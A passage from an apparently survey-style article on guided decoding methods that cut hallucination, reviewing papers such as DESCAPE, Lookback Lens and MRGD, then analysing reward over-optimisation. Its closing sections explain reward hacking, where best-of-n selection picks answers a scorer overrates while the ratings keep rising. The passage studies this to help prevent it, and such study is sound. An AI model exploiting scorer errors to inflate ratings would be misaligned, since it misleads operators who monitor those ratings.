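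The experiments gave KCTS "gold" knowledge, the passage that the dataset marks as right for the reply. A deployed system would have to find its own passages, and if it retrieved a wrong or irrelevant one, KCTS would push the reply towards it. Choi and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check whether the passage is true. The search is also slow. With $N$ simulations per token, KCTS needs $N$ passes through the base model and $N$ through the scorer for each token, whereas FUDGE needs one base-model pass and $k$ scorer passes. At 50 simulations per token, a 40-token reply would take 2,000 passes through each of KCTS's two models.

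### Probes and gradients in 2026

Without a reference passage, a scorer needs another source of information about the facts. DESCAPE, which Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) present in *Look Before You Leap*, looks for it inside the base model. Earlier studies had traced the recall of facts to certain middle layers of a transformer. Ryu and colleagues find the block of layers that matters most for factual answers by switching off one block at a time. For a candidate token $v$, they then define the signal

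$$\delta(v) = \ln p(v) - \ln p_{\text{off}}(v),$$

where $p$ is the token's normal probability and $p_{\text{off}}$ its probability with that block switched off. If switching off the block reduces a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.02, the signal is $\ln 30$, or 3.4.

The signal is near zero for words such as "the" and higher for names, numbers and other factual tokens. Hallucinated tokens are more likely than others to have unusually high values. DESCAPE therefore rewards moderate signals and penalizes very high ones. It adds 0.3 to a candidate token's log-probability if the signal is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts half of the excess if the signal is above 3. A token with a signal of 3.4 would lose 0.2. Beam search then keeps the five best continuations.

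Computing the signal directly would require a second pass through the base model at every step. DESCAPE instead uses a small probe to estimate it from the model's internal state and the candidate token, so decoding takes 1.10 times as long per token as greedy decoding. Ryu and colleagues trained the probe to predict the effect of switching off the layers, not whether a token is true. A correct fact that depends heavily on those layers could therefore produce the same high signal as a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that DESCAPE may penalise correct tokens.

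DESCAPE was tested for factual accuracy on five benchmarks with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Each table cell shows the score with greedy decoding, then the score with DESCAPE.

| Measure | Llama-3.1 | Mistral-v0.3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 62.9 → 62.0 | 66.3 → 67.6 | 65.0 → 66.4 |
| TruthfulQA, truth and informativeness combined | 44.4 → 48.5 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 39.7 → 42.2 |
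| FActScore | 47.1 → 67.2 | 47.0 → 47.9 | 40.7 → 40.8 |
| FreshQA, strict | 30.0 → 29.2 | 26.3 → 26.5 | 24.3 → 26.0 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 10.1 → 1.8 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 11.1 → 8.0 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 35.7 → 39.8 | 35.2 → 41.2 | 48.1 → 49.6 |

Llama's FActScore rose by 20 points, but the other two models improved by less than one point. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative but not more truthful. Exact match requires an answer to have the same wording as the reference, and Ryu and colleagues partly attribute the poor results on Natural Questions to longer answers. Telling the models to reply with only a name or short phrase raised the exact-match scores.

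The paper's smaller tests give further reason for caution. On 100 biographies, Llama scored 57.8 on FActScore when DESCAPE ran with both the bonus and the penalty set to zero, and 61.6 with both active. The signal added under four points there, so other parts of the decoding procedure may account for much of the 20-point gain. Two runs of the full method, each on a 100-question sample from TruthfulQA, scored 52.8 and 48.2, a difference about as large as Llama's improvement in the main test. For all three models, the probe version also scored higher on the combined TruthfulQA measure than a version using the real signal, which is odd if the method works because of the signal.

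Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, return to an ordinary reward model but use its gradients, as PPLM did with a classifier, to suggest tokens that the base model might not propose. Their method, GGRO, measures the uncertainty of each next-token distribution by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v).$$

Entropy is zero if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO uses the gradient to estimate which token would raise the reward most, inserts that token and lets the base model continue to the next uncertain position. It repeats this a few times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

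GGRO was effective on Lin and Zhang's safety, helpfulness and reasoning tasks. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 54.0% to 26.2%, compared with 34.3% for best-of-64. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 44.1% to 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64, which took more than three times as long. Some of these questions require factual knowledge, but the score reflects only the chosen option, not false statements in the explanation. Lin and Zhang did not use a hallucination benchmark, so GGRO, unlike DESCAPE, has not been directly tested for factuality.

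GGRO's trigger could also miss factual errors that the model makes confidently. In the example with Australia's capital, the next-token distribution has an entropy of only 0.71, although the most likely token is wrong. Lin and Zhang found that an entropy threshold of 1.5 best balanced safety and speed. At that threshold, GGRO would not intervene, and greedy decoding would still write "Sydney".

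## Choosing among candidate chunks and sentences

Selecting a few words or one sentence at a time is a compromise between token-level guidance and reranking. The scorer has more to judge than a single token, and the system can drop a bad sentence before the base model builds on it.

### The chunk algorithm

The methods in this section are variations on one loop, which Controlled Decoding also uses in its chunk version:

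1. The base model samples $k$ continuations of the current prefix. Each is a chunk, such as eight tokens or one sentence.
2. The scorer rates every chunk.
3. The system appends the chunk with the highest rating to the prefix and discards the others.
4. The loop starts again from the longer prefix and stops when a chosen chunk ends the answer.

The method is best-of-n when a chunk is as long as the answer, because the loop runs only once, and it approaches token-level guidance when a chunk is a single token. In the politeness example, the base model continued "Your plan is" with "stupid", "risky" or "bold" at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier rated "stupid" lowest and "bold" highest. The system now writes "stupid" only if all $k$ draws are "stupid", which has probability $0.5^k$. It writes "risky" with probability $0.8^k - 0.5^k$ and "bold" with probability $1 - 0.8^k$.

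With two draws, the three probabilities are 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, close to the 0.19, 0.46 and 0.35 from Bayes' theorem. With four draws they are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, so drawing more candidates has much the same effect as raising the exponent. The match is only approximate because selection depends on the order of the ratings, not their size. The probability of "bold" would rise just as much if its rating were barely above that of "risky".

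Choosing among chunks helps most with long answers. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Only one complete answer in 1,024 is free of errors, so 30 samples include such an answer 3% of the time. With five candidates for each sentence, at least one is right 97% of the time, and choosing with a perfect scorer would get all ten sentences right 73% of the time. The base model would generate a sixth as much text as it does for 30 complete answers.

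Real scorers make mistakes, and scoring ten candidates instead of one creates more opportunities for error. The simple loop also never revisits a choice, so it may keep a sentence that is true but hard to continue well. If chunks have a fixed number of tokens, one can end in the middle of a claim.

### Lookback Lens

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) used this loop to reduce contextual hallucination. Its scorer is a probe whose only input is the base model's attention weights. Before the model writes a token, each of its many attention heads assigns the earlier tokens weights that sum to one, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the head's output. The hypothesis was that a model is more likely to add unsupported details when its attention shifts from the source to its own recent text.

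Suppose that the context has $N$ tokens and that the model has written $t-1$ tokens so far. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$, its lookback ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}, \qquad A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_i.$$

Because the formula uses averages, a long document doesn't get a high ratio just for being long. If a head puts 80% of its weight on a context of 400 tokens and 20% on 20 new tokens, the average weights per token are 0.002 and 0.01, and the ratio is 0.17. If it puts 95% on the context, the ratio is 0.49, because context tokens and new tokens then get almost the same average weight.

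The base model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 ratios at each step. The probe averages each ratio over the chunk, which gives a vector $\bar{v}$, and applies logistic regression:

$$P(\text{supported} \mid \bar{v}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{v} + b).$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Some weights are negative, meaning that for those heads, more attention to the model's own text suggests the text is not hallucinated. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the text consistent with itself. A probe that used only the heads with positive weights, or only those with negative weights, performed clearly worse than one that used both, so the probe learned more than to favor attention to the source.

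For training data, the base model summarised 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. GPT-4o labelled 49.6% of the summaries fully correct. In a check of 70 examples, human raters accepted GPT-4o's label in 68, although they saw it before giving their own.

The system samples eight chunks of eight tokens each and keeps the one that this probe rates highest. The probe can't reweight individual tokens because the base model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so all candidates for that token have the same ratios and would get the same score. Scores differ only after the candidates have diverged for several steps.

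Chuang and colleagues ran the same loop with other scorers. One was a public entailment model trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, and another was a smaller-scale entailment model trained on their own data. The hidden-state probes take the base model's activations at one layer as input. The tests covered XSum (a different set of news articles to summarise), questions from Natural Questions with documents supplied, and the second turn of 50 conversations. GPT-4o graded the second turns from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the first.

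| Scorer | Correct XSum summaries | Correct answers | Faithfulness in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0% | 71.2% | 6.08 |
| Entailment model, 731,000 examples | 59.0% | 74.2% | 6.12 |
| Entailment model, own data | 44.1% | 72.5% | 5.72 |
| Hidden states, three layers | 47.5–48.9% | 73.0–73.9% | 5.49–5.71 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% | 6.27 |

On XSum, the number of summaries with a hallucination fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. In one case, greedy decoding added "$100m (£64m)", a sum that was not in the article, and the probe gave low scores to the chunks containing it. The reduction on XSum roughly matches that of an entailment model trained on 700 times as much data. The improvement on questions is weaker evidence for the probe, since every scorer in the table produced some gain there. All results come from single runs. GPT-4o also graded the XSum summaries,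 so the probe may have benefited from learning patterns in GPT-4o's grading.

The hidden-state probes failed on summaries despite excellent results in a conventional test. The next table gives the probability, in percent, that a detector scores a random supported chunk above a random hallucinated one, where guessing would give 50.

| Detector | Trained on | New chunks from the same task | Chunks from the other task |
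|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Answers | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 95.2 | 58.8 |
| Lookback Lens | Answers | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 85.3 | 66.0 |

On familiar material the hidden-state probe is about ten points better, but on the other task it is only slightly better than chance. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Activations contain a lot of information about a text's topic and wording, so a probe can learn features that happen to correlate with errors in one dataset. Lookback ratios contain much less of that information. The XSum result suggests that the hidden-state probe doesn't generalize even from one collection of news summaries to another.

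Detection scores don't fully explain the decoding results. The large entailment model scored only 57.1 on summary chunks of this length, well below the probe, yet it guided decoding just as well. Guided decoding, like reranking, depends on how the classifier orders candidates for the same input, whereas the detection test compares chunks from different texts.

Chunk length also matters more for the entailment model, which has to evaluate a statement. As chunks grew from 4 to 8 to 16 tokens, its XSum score rose from 57.3% to 59.0% to 62.1%. The probe's scores at those lengths were 53.2%, 58.6% and 57.7%.

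The probe can also work on a different base model. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, none of which corresponds to a particular head in the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression that estimates the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's, which let them apply the old probe without retraining it. The probe raised the share of correct XSum summaries by 3.2 points, from a baseline of 52.9%. The large entailment model reached 59.6%, about twice the gain. The probe brought no significant improvement when the task also changed from summarizing to answering questions.

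The probe takes almost no time to run, but generating the eight candidate chunks is slow. A response took 20 to 30 seconds with the 7B model and 40 to 60 seconds with the 13B model. If all eight chunks contain an error, the system still has to keep one of them.

### CLIP-guided decoding

Image captions suit this approach because a second model can check their short sentences against the picture. The base model is a vision-language model, which writes text about an image. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) used CLIP as the scorer. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well they match.

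Before building the system, Deng and colleagues examined where errors occur in captions. In three vision-language models, later sentences were more likely to name objects that were not in the image. Early mistakes leading to later ones can't fully explain this, because the pattern remained when the team counted only the first error in each caption. The base model's own probability for a sentence poorly predicted whether it was accurate, especially late in the caption. CLIP's score was a better predictor and worked about equally well at every position.

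Their method keeps several partial captions at once, as beam search does. It samples $M$ next sentences for each of $N$ partial captions and retains the best $N$ of the results. A caption $c$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_t$ gets the score

$$F(c) = (1-\alpha)\, f(c) + \frac{\alpha}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \cos(\text{image}, s_i),$$

where $f(c)$ is the average log-probability per token under the base model and $\alpha$ is normally 0.99. With $N = 1$, this is the basic loop with sentences as chunks. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, on images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The two error columns are the instance and caption versions of the CHAIR metric.

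| Captions kept ($N$) | Sentences sampled for each ($M$) | Named objects not in the image | Captions with such an object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | – | 13.1% | 44.7% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.9% | 37.7% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.0% | 34.5% | 10.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.1% | 29.7% | 19.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.8% | 28.4% | 29.8 |

With the default setting of three and three, captions became slightly shorter and mentioned 79.0% of the objects in the image, down from 81.3%. In a broader test of visual questions, the method improved results for most skills but worsened them for spatial reasoning. Deng and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's limited ability to capture how objects relate.

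The default scorer was SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. The method worked nearly as well (8.8% instead of 8.1%) with the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 itself uses to process images, which gave the scorer no visual information that the base model lacked. LLaVA-1.5 evidently doesn't make full use of its encoder when it writes, and separately comparing the sentence with the image recovers some of what it misses.

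### Multimodal reward-guided decoding

CLIP learned to match images with captions in general, so it may give a high score to a sentence that is mostly right but includes one invented object. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) present MRGD, a method that combines a scorer trained for this kind of error with another that rewards completeness.

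The hallucination reward model starts from PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, with a new layer that outputs one number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same image in which the preferred response has no hallucination and the other does. For ratings $r^+$ and $r^-$ of the two responses, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + (r^+ - 1)^2 + (r^-)^2.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The two squared terms pull the ratings of good responses towards 1 and those of bad ones towards 0, and this common scale lets the rating be combined with another one. The model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 68% of pairs from a dataset it had not trained on.

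The recall reward needs no training. An object detector lists the objects in the image, a language tool extracts the objects named in the caption, and a third model matches words with similar meanings. The reward is the number of matches divided by the number of detected objects. The detector found only 56% of the objects in COCO images.

A weight $w$ between 0 and 1 combines the rewards:

$$s = w\, r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{rec}}.$$

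In an example with a picture of boats on a lake, a sentence about boats of various sizes scores 1.14 for accuracy and 0.10 for recall, which gives a combined score of 0.62 at equal weights. Another sentence, which adds a golf course, scores −0.15 and 0.08, for a combined −0.04. The system normally samples 30 candidates for each sentence. It scores only complete sentences, because a reward model may give a good continuation a low score just because it breaks off mid-word.

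Mañas and colleagues compared MRGD with several fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5. Recall is the share of the objects in an image that the caption mentions.

| System | Decoding | Named objects not in the image | Captions with such an object | Recall | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Greedy | 15.05% | 48.94% | 81.30% | Own run |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked to be accurate | Greedy | 13.50% | 44.00% | 80.38% | Own run |
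| *Fine-tuned versions* | | | | | |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Greedy | 16.09% | 57.24% | 81.34% | Own run |
| EOS | Greedy | 12.3% | 40.2% | – | HALVA paper |
| HALVA | Unclear | 11.7% | 41.4% | – | HALVA paper |
| HA-DPO | Beam search, 5 | 11.0% | 38.2% | – | HALVA paper |
| mDPO | Unclear | 9.8% | 35.7% | – | mDPO paper |
| CSR | Beam search, 5 | 7.3% | 28.0% | – | CSR paper |
| POVID | Unclear | 5.4% | 31.8% | – | POVID paper |
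| *Guided decoding* | | | | | |
| CLIP-guided decoding | Sentence beam search | 9.48% | 37.48% | 80.11% | Own run |
| MRGD, $w = 1$ | 30 candidates | 4.53% | 18.19% | 76.04% | Own run |
| MRGD, $w = 0.5$ | 30 candidates | 5.34% | 22.54% | 78.63% | Own run |
| MRGD, $w = 0.25$ | 30 candidates | 7.67% | 32.63% | 81.56% | Own run |
| MRGD, $w = 0$ | 30 candidates | 24.20% | 73.42% | 85.23% | Own run |

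With full weight on the hallucination reward ($w = 1$), the share of invented objects fell by 70% and recall fell by about five points. A weight of 0.25 may be more useful because it halved the share of invented objects without lowering recall. One test image shows an otter beside two frisbees. The greedy-decoding caption called the animal a brown bear. The caption at $w = 1$ described an otter and "two circular objects". At $w = 0$, the caption named the otter and the frisbees but also included a boat that wasn't in the image.

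The table supports only a loose comparison with fine-tuning, because most of the fine-tuned figures come from other papers with different or unknown decoding settings. Most also lack a recall figure, so a model could have achieved a low error rate by naming fewer objects. POVID comes within a point of the best MRGD result on the instance measure. MRGD also generates about 30 times as much text per caption as greedy decoding, and part of its reward model's training data came from the POVID project. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* reports that adding 83,000 preference pairs to the reward model's training data raised the share of invented objects from 5.34% to 7.83% at $w = 0.5$.

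*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* includes a supplementary test of how much of the gain is due to the trained scorer, replacing it with off-the-shelf SigLIP and keeping the 30 candidates. At $w = 1$, the share of invented objects was 7.19% and recall was 73.71%. Searching with a ready-made scorer thus accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in invented objects. The trained reward model accounts for the rest and loses less recall.

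Choosing sentence by sentence was much more efficient than choosing among whole captions. MRGD with 5 candidates per sentence had a lower share of invented objects than best-of-30, as expected from the ten-sentence example. With 10 candidates, its share was 5.76% and it took 6.8 seconds per image, compared with 1.35 seconds for greedy decoding. Beam search with 30 beams took 15 seconds and did slightly worse than greedy decoding, so extra computation helps little here when the base model's own probabilities guide the search.

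The same reward models worked on newer base models without retraining, but they had less to correct. Llama-3.2-Vision had already gone through preference training that included visual examples. With full weight on the hallucination reward, its share of invented objects fell from 5.82% to 4.38%, and its recall fell from 71.5% to 69.5%. All of these figures cover only objects.

### Phase-wise self-reward decoding

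MRGD depends on preference data that others collected. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (April 2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues obtained their training labels from the base model instead. They also used shorter chunks, called phases, which end at a punctuation mark or a conjunction. In captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 500 COCO images, the error rate peaked at the beginning of each phase and then declined, so their method, PSRD, acts on the first token of a phase.

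To build the scorer, Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write captions under normal conditions and under conditions that provoke errors, such as a noisy image or a request for plausible additions. They then asked it whether each phrase matched the clean image. Its answers agreed with an external checking tool 87% of the time. The researchers trained a CLIP model on these answers to act as the scorer, giving less weight to those LLaVA-1.5 was unsure about. The approach relies on the idea that a model can recognise an error more easily than it can avoid one while writing.

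The search stops at the first phrase that is good enough instead of always comparing a fixed number:

1. The system tries up to five of the most likely first tokens, completes the phrase from each and accepts the first phrase whose rating exceeds a threshold of 30.
2. If none passes, it returns to the highest-rated start and applies contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that depend on the clean image over tokens that the model would also write for a distorted one. It adjusts the strength of the contrast until the phrase passes.
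3. If that fails, it tries the other starts in the same way and finally falls back on the best phrase from the first step.

The system uses the last two ratings to estimate the contrast strength it needs. If a phrase scores 24 without contrast and 26 at a strength of 0.5, its rating rises by 4 points per unit of strength. The phrase is still 4 points short, so the system adds one unit plus a 10% margin and tries 1.6.

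On AMBER, a caption benchmark with about 1,000 images, PSRD halved the share of invented objects from 7.8% to 3.9%. Coverage, AMBER's term for recall, fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. Most of the benefit came from choosing between several starts. With only the most likely first token, the error rate was 8.3% to 8.5%, no better than without guidance. Three starts gave 6.7% to 7.3%, and five gave about 4%. Intervening later in the phrase raised the rate to 6.1%.

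Training the scorer was essential in this setting. When ordinary CLIP similarity replaced the trained scorer, the share of invented objects rose to 8.7% and coverage fell to 41.7%. This seems to conflict with the success of CLIP-guided decoding, but a short phrase gives CLIP less information than a sentence does, and a fixed threshold may not suit CLIP's scores.

PSRD took about four times as long as M3ID, a contrastive method without a scorer. PSRD also reduced errors in three other base models. With LLaVA-NeXT, the share of invented objects fell from 7.1% to 4.7%, but coverage also fell, from 55.8% to 45.3%.

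The three image methods can be compared on AMBER using the same base model, LLaVA-1.5. The rows above PSRD's baseline come from Mañas and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues, whose figures for the unguided model differ slightly.

| System | Named objects not in the image | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 7.6% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| CLIP-guided decoding | 5.1% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
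| MRGD, $w = 0.5$ | 4.4% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| MRGD, $w = 1$ | 3.4% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| Unguided baseline for PSRD | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| PSRD | 3.9% | 20.1% | 48.2% |
| RLAIF-V (fine-tuned) | 2.9% | 16.0% | 50.2% |
| HSA-DPO (fine-tuned) | 2.1% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that PSRD outperforms earlier methods that don't change the base model's weights. They say the MRGD figures in their table (4.4%, 21.9% and 62.5%) use the balanced setting of $w = 0.5$, but these match the figures Mañas and colleagues report for a different base model, SmolVLM-2. At $w = 1$, MRGD with LLaVA-1.5 is better than PSRD on all three measures, though it needs external preference data. The two fine-tuned models hallucinate fewer objects than any of the guided systems, and they generate each caption only once.

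## What goes wrong when a scorer is optimised

A system that keeps the highest-rated answer also favours answers that its scorer overrates. This does little harm with a few candidates, but with many it can cancel the benefit of selection. In over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, the ratings of the chosen answers keep rising while their true quality stalls or falls. The problem isn't limited to reward models, because entailment models and probes make errors too.

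### How selection picks out errors

An answer's rating is its true quality plus the scorer's error. Suppose that a user asks when a bridge opened, and that the base model gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, plainly stated | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right year | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong year, with an invented opening ceremony | 2% | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

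This scorer looks excellent in a conventional test because it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 97% of the time. But best-of-n returns the invented ceremony whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns the right year with probability $0.98^n - 0.68^n$.

| Candidates | Average rating | Average true quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
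| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 1.36 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

Quality peaks at eight candidates. With 64 candidates, the system is right less often than the base model alone, yet its average rating is the highest in the table. An operator who monitored only the ratings would think the system was still improving.

The selected answer tends to carry a favourable error. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The curse alone doesn't make quality fall as candidates are added. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning rating is error, but the winner's quality still rises from 0.73 with four candidates to 1.25 with sixteen. Quality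 falls only if the very highest ratings belong mostly to bad answers, like the invented ceremony.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a proxy and checked the result against the gold model. According to the summary by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), optimising the proxy far enough made the gold reward fall, and best-of-n tended to do better than reinforcement learning as long as the system stayed close to the base model.

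Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its original distribution than best-of-n does. Best-of-n with 64 candidates has a theoretical divergence of at most 3.2 nats, and Eisenstein and colleagues found much higher values in their reinforcement learning runs. In some of those runs, the training reward kept rising while the score from a larger, separate reward model fell. Best-of-n is safer partly because it is a weaker form of optimisation. Choosing among $n$ candidates can multiply the probability of a bad answer by at most $n$.

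The choice of judge affects how much over-optimisation a study detects. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and a prompted language model that was not trained on these data. With the language model as judge, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### Finding the point where quality peaks

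Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how far a system can safely go. In their simplest example, $u$ is an answer's position in the ranking by rating, from 0 to 1, and its quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Quality rises with the rating up to a position of 0.92 and then drops to zero. The average quality of the best of $n$ is

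$$\frac{n}{C\,(n+12)(n+13)}, \qquad C \approx 0.0294,$$

where $C$ scales the highest possible quality to 1. The average is 0.19 for one candidate, 0.68 for 12 or 13, and 0.32 for 80.

They also state a theorem that, as $n$ grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. For example, suppose answers are true only at positions below 0.5 or between 0.99 and 0.999. The best of $n$ is then true with probability $0.5^n + 0.999^n - 0.99^n$, which falls from 51% for one candidate to 9% for ten, rises to 68% for 200 and then falls towards zero. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the rating up to some point and falls beyond it. Even then, quality may not start to fall until $n$ is larger than an operator can use in practice.

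The tuning method HedgeTune relies on quality having a single peak. It takes a sample of answers with both ratings and true quality scores, then calculates the setting at which quality stops improving. For factual answers, the quality scores could come from people or from a slow claim-checker, which would need to run only on this sample.

The setting may be the number of candidates, or it may control how strongly selection favours high ratings. In soft best-of-n, the system draws one of the $n$ candidates at random, choosing candidate $i$ with probability

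$$\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ every candidate has the same chance of being chosen, and at very high values the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. Suppose that of 16 answers to the bridge question, ten are wrong, five are right and one describes the ceremony. Best-of-n always returns the answer about the ceremony. With $\beta = 2$, the soft rule returns it 30% of the time and a right answer 55% of the time. As the number of candidates grows, the soft rule's chance of returning a right answer settles at 67%, compared with 27% for best-of-64. But ordinary best-of-n with eight candidates reaches 80%, so in this example limiting the number of candidates works better than softening the selection.

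Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random for each question. Under their assumptions, its divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average rating.

Their first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the ratings at the top of the scale. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 candidates. The second experiment used general instructions, with small reward models trained on another reward model's preferences, as in Gao's design. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and tuning recovered the peak. In others, higher ratings went with lower true quality from the start, and the best policy was to ignore the ratings. Khalaf and colleagues did not test factual accuracy.

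### When good answers are rare

The safe number of candidates also depends on how often the base model produces a good answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by comparing the base model $\pi$ with a better target distribution $\pi^*$:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

This number is called coverage, but it rises as good answers become rarer, whereas the chance that at least one candidate is right falls. If the target always gives one particular right answer, and the base model gives it with probability $p$, then $C^* = 1/p$. $C^*$ is 10 for an answer with a probability of 10%, and 200 for one with a probability of 0.5%.

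For quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the target by at most roughly

$$\frac{C^*}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's average squared error on the base model's answers. The first term shrinks as more candidates make a good answer more likely to appear. The second grows as they give the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. With $C^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 1.06 for ten candidates, 0.30 for 100 and 0.64 for 1,000. With $C^* = 200$, the bound never drops below 0.81, which is almost no guarantee at all. These are worst-case limits and actual results may be much better, but they suggest that obscure facts are doubly difficult. The system needs many candidates to find the right answer, and those same candidates expose more of the scorer's errors.

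Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can be worse than necessary even with the ideal number of candidates. If the scorer's average squared error falls by a factor of 64, the best achievable guarantee improves by a factor of 8, but the guarantee for best-of-n improves by a factor of only 4.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's base probability by

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - c}{s}\right),$$

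where $s$ controls how cautious the system is and $c$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Answers rated below $c$ drop out. Above it, the factor grows in a straight line with the rating, whereas the exponential in soft best-of-n gives extreme ratings far more influence. In the bridge example, $s = 0.33$ gives $c = 0$. The plain wrong answers disappear, the right year gets a factor of 3.0 and the ceremony 4.5, so the system is right 91% of the time. Extra candidates only bring it closer to that figure. A less cautious $s = 0.1$ lowers it to 84%, and in practice nobody knows the best value in advance.

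The experiments used mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model generated up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with no selection, first for best-of-n and then for InferenceTimePessimism.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
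| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

The margins of error are about one point for GSM8K and four to six for the other two, so the remedy clearly improves on best-of-n only with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. There, best-of-n gave worse answers than no selection, and the remedy prevented this. The comparison also favours the remedy, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $s$ but did not tune the number of candidates for best-of-n. With the two larger reward models, best-of-n was far better than no selection even at 8,192 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly reports that another pessimistic method's accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with the number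 of samples, while that of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. If only one of five scorers gives the ceremony an extra 1.5, the ceremony's average rating is 0.3, well below the right year's 1. If all five make the same mistake, the average is 1.5 and the ceremony still ranks above the right year.

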